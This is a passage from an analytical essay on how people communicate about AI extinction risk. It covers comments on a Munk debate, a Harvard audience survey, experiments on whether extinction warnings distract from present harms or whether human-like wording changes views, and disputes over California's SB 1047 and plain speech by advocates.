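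On the first point, a commenter suggested that LeCun agreed there was a risk but thought it small. The writer disagreed and drew a deliberately silly comparison. Humanity would die out if everybody jumped off a cliff at once, but nobody needs a law or a research programme to prevent it. The writer thought LeCun saw AI in much the same way, as something that ordinary good sense will keep safe. If so, the real disagreement is over whether it is easy to build an AI that does what people want. The writer thought that LeCun's design would fail to do this, and that most of his other arguments depended on its succeeding. For instance, his claim that good people will have more powerful AI than bad people assumes that somebody knows how to make a powerful AI good.

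Another commenter objected to the meteor comparison because several space agencies could independently calculate a meteor's path and publish their working, whereas no groups of comparable standing have done this for AI. The writer's analysis had already addressed the demand for such calculations. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, nobody could produce a tested model of the danger, but it would be foolish to call the danger negligible. The example shows that a risk can be worth taking seriously before anyone can measure it, but not that AI is such a risk. People in the example can see the spaceships, whereas Bengio and Mitchell disagreed about whether there is comparable evidence of danger from AI.

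Commenters also argued about what each side had to prove. One thought that supporters of the motion needed to show only a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, while opponents had to show that the chance was practically zero. Another replied that if a small chance of a terrible outcome is enough, the same reasoning could justify almost anything. A third wanted supporters to explain, step by step, how AI could cause a catastrophe. The writer preferred to leave such details out of a short debate and argue only that the possibility deserves attention. Leaving them out spares speakers from quibbles about one scenario but gives listeners less to check.

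### The Harvard book talk

The other event was a Harvard Science Book Talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

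About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Katja Grace's team had asked it of AI researchers in 2023. This version added the assumption that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were, and whether they agreed with the 2023 statement, signed by Bengio, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only the second survey asked how much they had known about the subject before that day.

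The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because with such wide ranges a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it, too large a difference to put down to chance. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

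People who had known less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

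Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected. People who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical, and this audience started with a median of 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in Grace's survey. About half of the attendees are missing from the results, and they may have been less impressed. Some people may also have felt they should report more concern after listening to Soares for an hour, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

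The Harvard survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in the room and answering the same question twice. A survey experiment could do so if some people instead heard a critic of Soares or a talk on another subject. Random switching could have produced the small swing in the Munk vote, but not the Harvard result, in which 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down.

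Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people updated their beliefs. But people who have just heard a persuasive speaker would probably feel more confident even if the speaker were wrong, so we can't tell from the survey whether they weighed the evidence well.

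Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because the arguments were new to them. But if hearing the arguments raises people's estimates permanently, those who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people later hear objections that cancel it. The groups may also have differed in other ways, and people may have misjudged how much they knew before the talk. Asking the same 89 people again after three months would show whether the change had lasted.

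## Experiments on two fears about what the public will believe

Everyone at the Munk Debate and the Harvard talk had chosen to spend an evening on the danger of AI. Online experiments also reach people who are less interested in the subject, and researchers have used them to test two common fears about the public. Some critics fear that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Some also fear that human-like language, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks", gives people false ideas about AI.

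### The 2023 statement and the charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but nobody in Meta's leadership did.

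The organisers openly aimed to influence what people believe. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. They hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, according to *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, an announcement published the same day. The statement was a single sentence, too short to include reasons, so most readers could judge it only by who had signed.

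Critics replied within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes an evidence-focused case that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. It argues that a reckless or malicious person using AI will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. The editors of *Nature* relied more on a belief-focused argument. In an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, they told people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI poses risks today, and called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive.

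Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a longer version of the complaint in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an essay in Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that misdirect regulators to imaginary scenarios, and that the public and regulators "must not fall for this maneuver". The magazine printed the essay in February 2024 as *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

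Hanna and Bender make an evidence-focused claim, that language models cannot understand or reason and that all-powerful machines are a fantasy. They also make a belief-focused claim, that talk of such machines draws attention away from real harm. The second claim depends on the first, as Mitchell's similar complaint did at the Munk Debate. If the chance of extinction is 10%, moving some attention to it may be a good decision, just as a family should stop discussing a dripping tap when somebody smells gas. The phrase "fall for" is also open to the condescension objection, since the essay contains no evidence that the public is easily fooled.

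Most of the people who warned of extinction said they wanted present harms addressed too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in its press release that governments should confront the danger while also dealing with misuse and misinformation. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took the extinction risk seriously but thought people should also discuss present harms. So the charge must be that warnings distract people from present harms whatever the speakers intend.

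Critics say that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through effects such as more hype and more investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that, for each effect, they need to show that it occurs, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it takes attention away from something else. Investment in AI did rise, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the talk of existential risk. Even if such talk did attract investors, the money may not have made anyone care less about biased software.

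### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

The simplest form of the distraction claim is that a person who reads about extinction will then care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

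Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about present harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ only in subject.

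In February, the researchers asked survey respondents how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of outcome. They later realised that this question mixed up several things. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

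| Question about present harms | Survey | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
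| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would cause, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The negative estimate, from May, is the best evidence for the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The effect is plausible, because unfair hiring software may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But it didn't appear in the larger June survey.

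It is hard to say what a drop of 0.42 on the impact question means. Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about as high as that of present harms and of AI's benefits. If they had been rating how bad each outcome would be, they should have rated extinction far above biased software. They may instead have been rating how much each subject mattered to them, or comparing each outcome with others of its kind.

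The surveys also did not quite measure distraction, because asking people about a subject they have stopped thinking about makes them think about it again. A man who hasn't thought about facial recognition for a month may still rate it 8 out of 10 in a survey. The experiment also added headlines without removing any, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests.

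In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes carefully said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from an experiment with five headlines and no follow-up. The commentary is more persuasive about the researcher's bias. Hoes had announced the paper by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", so she was probably not hoping for a result that favored people who warn of extinction.

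### Laws, money and searches

Warnings could also do harm without changing anyone's opinion, by changing what institutions spend time and money on. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for signs of this in the months after the statement. The analysis appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Grunewald disclosed that he works in AI governance and is closer to people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

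Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that other national and international bodies were already working on present harms. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence that existential risk draws attention away from present harms, but thought it natural for an international meeting to concentrate on global dangers.

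He also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Foundations can take months to decide, so a grant made in August may be weak evidence of the effect of a statement published at the end of May. In November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms.

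Grunewald measured public interest by Google searches since January 2022 and tried to remove the effect of rising interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for Bender by 0.4, perhaps because journalists writing about extinction wanted a critic to quote. For the other ten topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The method is valid only if no unmeasured event affects both kinds of search, and he admitted that some event probably does.

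This evidence shows that attention to present harms did not collapse, but not what would have happened without the warnings. For example, funding for work on present harms might have doubled after ChatGPT when it would have tripled without the statement. The critics would then be right that the statement cost them money, even though funding grew.

Grunewald eventually decided that the argument about distraction was unimportant. A tiny risk of extinction deserves almost no attention whether or not it distracts anyone, and a substantial risk deserves a lot. He thought people should argue about the size of the risks, because agreement on that would settle what counts as a distraction.

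Neither study observed a legislator, a funder or an editor choosing between two subjects. Hoes and Gilardi questioned members of the public, who don't set budgets or plan front pages, and Grunewald saw the results of many decisions but not the reasons for them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, similarly concludes that the headline experiments count against simple distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

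*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a warning from the British House of Lords that exaggerated concerns about human existence must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The warning shows that the Lords wanted to avoid being distracted, but not whether other politicians managed it. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts politicians still lack evidence that it does. A researcher could test this by sending half of a group of legislators' offices a briefing on extinction and the other half a briefing on an unrelated subject, then offering all of them a meeting about biased hiring software. If fewer offices in the extinction group accepted, the result would support the critics' claim.

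### Why some people disagreed with the statement

Many experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular ideas about AI came from science fiction rather than from the technology. People who warn of extinction often expect the public to associate their warnings with science fiction and dismiss them.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults within days of the statement's publication and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but that 68% would say they worried about AI at most a little in their daily lives. Most people could apparently agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority without thinking about it much, which makes it less likely that the statement displaced their other worries.

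Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) is a follow-up study of the minority who disagreed with the statement. A new sample of 1,101 Americans on Prolific read the statement, said whether they agreed, and briefly explained why. The researchers analysed the 342 explanations from people who disagreed. One researcher sorted them by theme, and another reviewed the sorting and coded them again. An answer could belong to several themes, but only to those the person had stated explicitly. For example, writing that AI was "nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that it could cause extinction.

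| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is incapable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

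Few people made the mistakes that experts expect. Only about ten mentioned science fiction, and two thought that AI would need a body to do harm. At most 14% of the explanations were that AI can be controlled, is incapable or lacks a body, and some of those are not mistakes. A few people who cited control meant only that governments could regulate AI, which is a prediction about politics. Others seemed confused. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another argued that companies must have complete control over AI because they can filter out illegal answers.

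The most common reason is that other problems are a higher priority, which a person can believe while fully understanding the risk. Many wrote that war or pandemics were more serious, and others named climate change, which the statement does not mention. Among people younger than the median age, 43% gave this kind of reason, compared with 28% of older people. These respondents, at least, were not distracted from other problems by the warning of extinction, since they immediately thought of one that worried them more.

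Some of their objections may come from the statement's wording. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. Several people objected to the stronger meaning, including one who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that such a person might still support action on AI. This misreading was far more common than the belief that AI needs a body, and the signatories could have avoided it by adding a few words.

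People who said AI was not yet a threat are harder to classify. One complained that Siri couldn't take down text messages reliably, and another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Many seemed to assume that a danger which doesn't exist today needs no work today. That would be a mistake if preparation takes many years, but they may instead have believed the danger was distant and there would be time to deal with it later. Their explanations, a sentence or two each, are too short to tell which.

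As the researchers acknowledge, people do not always know why they hold an opinion. Someone who lost one argument against the statement might also find another. Nobody coded the explanations of people who agreed, so the results would look the same if a third of them had been thinking of *The Terminator*. The survey therefore cannot test Hanna and Bender's worry that the public accepts warnings for bad reasons.

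### Human-like and neutral descriptions

Bender is also a prominent critic of the way people describe AI. She objects to the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests that the system perceives and experiences things. Other critics say that such language leads people to overestimate what AI can do, which might frighten workers or encourage the police to trust facial recognition too much. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, observed that these arguments rest on the largely untested assumption that describing AI in human terms changes how people see it.

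They tested it between January and May 2026 with Americans on Prolific who had no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. The articles were about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services such as Netflix and Amazon). The researchers edited published texts that took no side on AI, making a human-like and a neutral version of each.

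The edits changed the wording but kept the content. In the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the neutral version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were called "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other. The researchers kept 815 of the 900 responses, all from people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. These included 366 people who had read human-like articles and 352 who had read neutral ones.

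The remaining 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers called this the Doomsday condition and used it to check that the experiment could detect a change in people's answers. If nobody's answers changed after reading any of the texts, a finding that human-like words had no effect would be worthless, because the experiment might be unable to detect one.

After reading the Doomsday articles, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect means that the results are ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. The factor was about 147,000 for the change in opinion about AI's effect on society and 37 for the change in confidence in safety testing.

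The wording made much less difference. The researchers used 13 measures, which covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The table shows how many of the 13 fell into each category.

| Articles compared | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence of an effect |
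|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of system together | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The only sign of an effect was a weak one, on the question of whether AI will equal human teachers within 10 to 20 years. With so many comparisons, one weak result could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and counted the human-like expressions they used. People who read articles describing language models in human-like terms did not use more of these expressions afterward, with a Bayes factor of 18 against any difference. Use of the expressions did increase after the Doomsday articles. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7, and elsewhere they describe a factor of 2.9 as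 weak.

The Doomsday condition supports the main result better on some questions than on others. It clearly changed answers on two of the 13 measures. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it changed answers about people losing control of AI, even though the articles were about catastrophe. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden any change. The experiment is therefore most convincing on AI's overall effect on society, where a warning changed answers a lot and human-like wording changed them little or not at all.

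The 13 measures also left out some of what critics worry about. They covered responsibility, control, jobs, testing and benefits, but not whether people think a chatbot has experiences, which is the worry behind the complaint about "hallucination". The articles were also written by people describing AI, and a chatbot that says "I" and offers sympathy may affect its users in other ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* includes unwarranted trust and emotional attachment among the dangers.

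### Years of exposure

The critics' best reply is that people have heard for years that computers learn, think and decide, and 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot. Reading "smart engines" instead of "algorithms" in an article will hardly change their ideas about AI, and eight pages of neutral prose are unlikely to undo them. On this view, both groups started with the same false picture of AI, and the experiment compared slightly different amounts of added exposure to human-like language.

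Hou and colleagues accept much of this. They say that one reading has little or no effect, and that effects too small for their sample to detect might matter if they build up over time or reach millions of people. Suppose that each article moves a reader by a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale, far too little for the experiment to detect. A hundred articles would move that reader by a whole point if the effects add up, but would do almost nothing if each effect fades within a week.

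The reply therefore shows that the fear could still be justified, but gives no evidence that it is. Critics objected to human-like language for its effects before anyone had measured many of them, and the direct tests so far have not supported the critics. Besides their own experiment, Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI products, co-written by Bender, in which human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust overall. Writers can still avoid "hallucination" because they think it is inaccurate. That reason is evidence-focused and needs no experiment on readers.

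A longer study could test the reply directly. Researchers could ask several thousand people to install a browser extension, which would replace descriptions of AI as human-like with neutral ones for half of them, and question everyone after six months and after a year. If their parents agreed, children who have heard little about AI would be even better subjects, since they would have fewer ideas to unlearn.

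## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over saying plainly what one believes

People who agree that AI might kill everyone disagree about how much of their view to share in public. Some adapt the message to what they think listeners will accept. Others say everything they believe about the risk, and think adapting the message is dishonest, ineffective or both. One of their longest-running arguments is about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

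In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, writes that the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The first drafts were slightly stricter, but legislators soon weakened them. Soares had advised friends among the drafters to be much more explicit that AI could cause extinction, and to propose rules strict enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them told him that the outcome had proved his advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a slightly weaker one might have become law.

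Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would protect established technology companies from newcomers. Both men were treating AI as an ordinary industry rather than something that might kill them. Soares thought their reaction was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and he wrote that a bill like that looks "fishy".

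### Why the veto supports both readings

The drafter thinks that a bill loses support as it becomes more alarming, while Soares thinks that a half-measure does badly because nobody can see what it is for. Both would have expected a moderate bill to struggle, so its failure isn't evidence for one view over the other, as Soares admits. Suppose a veto was 60% likely under either theory. Someone who thought the drafter's theory three times as likely as Soares's before the veto should still think so afterwards. Only a bolder or milder bill, put before the same governor, could have tested one view against the other.

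Soares and the drafter may also disagree less than they seem to. In the comments under his post, Soares recalled telling the drafters that a bolder bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public discussion, though he warned that this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and the drafter agreed about a bolder bill's chances of passing but disagreed about the bill's purpose.

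A commenter called Buck asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stricter. He thought that the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it, and who had probably persuaded Newsom, surely would not have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed narrowly at extinction, rather than a stricter version of SB 1047. He had no firm view on whether that bill would have passed, but he thought that SB 1047 had damaged the discussion by implying that annual reports were an adequate response.

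Cruz and Vance are weak evidence for that. Neither had a vote in California, and as Soares quotes them they were talking about regulation in general, so they might have said the same without SB 1047. Soares also describes two later remarks. Cruz asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, how real the prospect of killer robots was. When Vance was asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought these were bad signs, but Soares thought they were good ones because both men were at least discussing the real problem. But if politicians ignoring the danger counts against cautious messages, and politicians brushing it aside counts in favour of blunt ones, it is hard to think of a remark that would have counted against Soares. He would need to say beforehand what he would count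 as a bad sign.

*tlevin's shortform* defends approaches like the drafter's more generally, arguing that people in AI policy think too much about the Overton window and too little about how a radical proposal can make its proponents and their allies look unreasonable. tlevin adds that a small law, once passed, is hard to reverse and leaves less to ask for next time. In tlevin's experience, the more effective people in Washington look for such small wins instead of demanding everything and then making concessions. But tlevin knew of little systematic evidence on either side. Buck thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the danger of AI seizing control, although it fell far short of what he wanted.

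### Two arguments for plain speech

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, were harsher than Soares in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people in AI safety who reasoned that it would be good if everyone stopped trying to build AGI, but that this won't happen, so they should promote something feasible and avoid extreme statements that would damage their credibility. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because they consider it a lie to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, whatever the motive.

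Leahy and Alfour's example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said that many people praised these policies loudly while privately believing that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop. When the two called for a stop, others told them that they were in the minority even among people worried about AI.

This is an argument about coordination. Suppose that 60 of 100 experts want AI companies to stop, but only five say so. A legislator who relies on public statements will conclude that 5% want it, and the sixth expert to speak will look like an extremist. Each expert who speaks makes it easier for the next. Leahy and Alfour meant this when they told readers who felt stuck in the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". The argument is belief-focused because it concerns what legislators infer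 from silence, but it gives a reason to say more instead of less. It depends on many experts silently holding this view, which an anonymous survey could establish.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that hiding a belief may be misleading but isn't what people usually call a lie, and that promoting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Similarly, a person can think that a perfect society would pause AI but that scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in ours.

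The commenter is right about the word and about second-best policies. But the wage campaigner is honest only because they will mention the $20 to anyone who asks, and Leahy and Alfour complained that people in AI safety kept quiet about their equivalent. Those people could have answered the complaint by adding one sentence. Another commenter complained that the most popular reply to the post was about its rhetoric, even though the post's main claim would have had large consequences if true.

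Leahy and Alfour also say that people should be honest even when they expect honesty to increase the chance of catastrophe. That is a moral principle, so evidence about audiences can't refute it. But they add a prediction that evidence could test, which is that lies do more damage than the liar expects by misleading potential allies and encouraging others to lie.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, relies more on predictions. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI (2024), in its communications strategy, says that it doesn't want to shift the Overton window but to "shatter it". Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. MIRI declined for three reasons:

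- Many organisations already take the pragmatic approach, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, so hardly anyone is giving the candid version.
- Audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and know when someone is manipulating them.
- Legislators compromise by habit, and will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, their children's included.

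MIRI's first reason relies on a division of labour, in which its candour is valuable partly because others are diplomatic. This fits poorly with Leahy and Alfour's view that everyone should speak plainly, since someone who prefers diplomacy could accept MIRI's reason and carry on as before. The second and third reasons are claims about audiences, for which the strategy offers no data. MIRI does acknowledge that it is hard to measure which of its channels work, that it may lose invitations in the short term, and that it is probably making some mistakes.

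### What Soares means by courage

Soares defines courage by what people say, not how forcefully they say it. A courageous speaker names what they think is the real problem. They can do so politely, adding that a senator need not agree and that they can work together on other things meanwhile. In his six examples, whether the speaker counts as courageous depends on what they believe.

| What the speaker says | What the speaker believes | Verdict |
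|---|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity shouldn't be running it | The same | Good |
| This is not a tiny risk but your most likely cause of death | The same | Good |
| Nobody should be racing, but I am, because I think I'd do it better than the next person | The same | Good |
| We can all agree that terrorists shouldn't get help from AI to make bioweapons | Superintelligence is the pressing danger | Bad |
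| Even if the chance is very small, it deserves attention because so much is at stake | The danger is substantial | Bad |
| In unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilisation at risk | The danger is substantial | Bad |

The fourth statement would be honest from someone who worried mainly about bioweapons. Soares's test is whether speakers have said what they think the central problem is, not whether they have alarmed the listener as much as possible. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% passes by saying so. Another commenter said that people who don't believe everyone will die should work out what they do believe with confidence and say that.

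The fifth statement may also be bad tactics. People often hear that they should care about some remote possibility because the stakes are enormous, and they learn to ignore that argument. One commenter had come across many readers of sceptical blogs who thought this was the whole case for worrying about AI and resented it as a trick. A speaker who says "even if it's tiny" to sound moderate can therefore seem less credible than one who says "I think it's about one in four".

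Soares's best anecdote comes from a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed worry that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had misjudged their listener, which the National Academies committee found communicators often do. But one official's opinion is weak evidence of what other officials think, and Soares was not free to give details that anyone could check.

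A PauseAI volunteer's account describes something closer to a trial of the softer approach. The volunteer had expected people who joined over other issues to become concerned about extinction later, as people who give up meat for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. The campaign got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody joined. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The volunteer now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does. The account is useful evidence that the softer approach can fail, but nobody showed the same artists a message about extinction, which might have failed too.

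### Who endorsed the book

Soares's main evidence was the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is as blunt as its title, and before publication he and Yudkowsky asked prominent people to endorse it. He describes the results by group:

- Few of the very famous people they emailed without an introduction, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, replied.
- Most people who work in AI declined to comment.
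- Most elected officials also declined, though some praised the book privately.
- They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
- Most of the people they reached through distant personal connections, among them the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, gave a solid endorsement.

Soares deserves credit for explaining how he got the endorsements, since most publishers print only the praise. The national security group is the most informative because he gives its size. But even if the seven had been a random sample of the profession, the true proportion who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. He gives no total for the people reached through connections, because the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". He couldn't recall a failure in that group but thought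 there had probably been some. In the same post, he was also asking readers to pre-order the book.

One commenter replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if he had picked only the best, because most authors could not find endorsers like these however hard they looked. That is true, and it shows that some respected people will publicly endorse an alarming book. But they might have endorsed a milder one too, so we can't tell from this whether bluntness helped.

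The elected officials are the most relevant to SB 1047, and they fit the drafter's theory fairly well. Some liked the book, but at the time of writing no member of Congress who had praised it privately would do so publicly. Presumably they thought endorsing it would hurt them. Soares thinks the book could help end this silence. The drafter, who was advising him on which names would impress Washington, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton window was. But the drafter wasn't sure SB 1047 should have been bolder, because an approach that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

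Buck thought the Overton window had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that the dinner came before the advances that alarmed Washington in early 2025. He partly credited people who had spent two years presenting legislators with blunt arguments and worrying demonstrations. AI improved over the same period that advocates became blunter, so neither man could separate the two effects.

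### When plain speakers condescend

Soares had advised people to present the danger as obvious and sensible instead of seeming ashamed of it, because listeners copy the speaker's attitude. Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but he objected to presenting the danger as obvious. He said speakers should talk differently about a claim depending on whether listeners accept it, reject it, have never considered it or are unsure about it. If someone treats a contested claim as obvious, he said, listeners will wonder "whether you think they're an idiot" and feel less free to ask for the reasons. A blogger had once criticised one of Buck's own talks for this.

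Plain speakers usually raise the objection of condescension against people who soften their message, but Buck's point is that it can also apply to plain speakers. A speaker who withholds a claim because they think the listener would mishandle it treats the listener's judgement as worthless, and so does one who asserts the claim as if only a fool could doubt it. The second may be ruder because the speaker shows this disregard directly to the listener.

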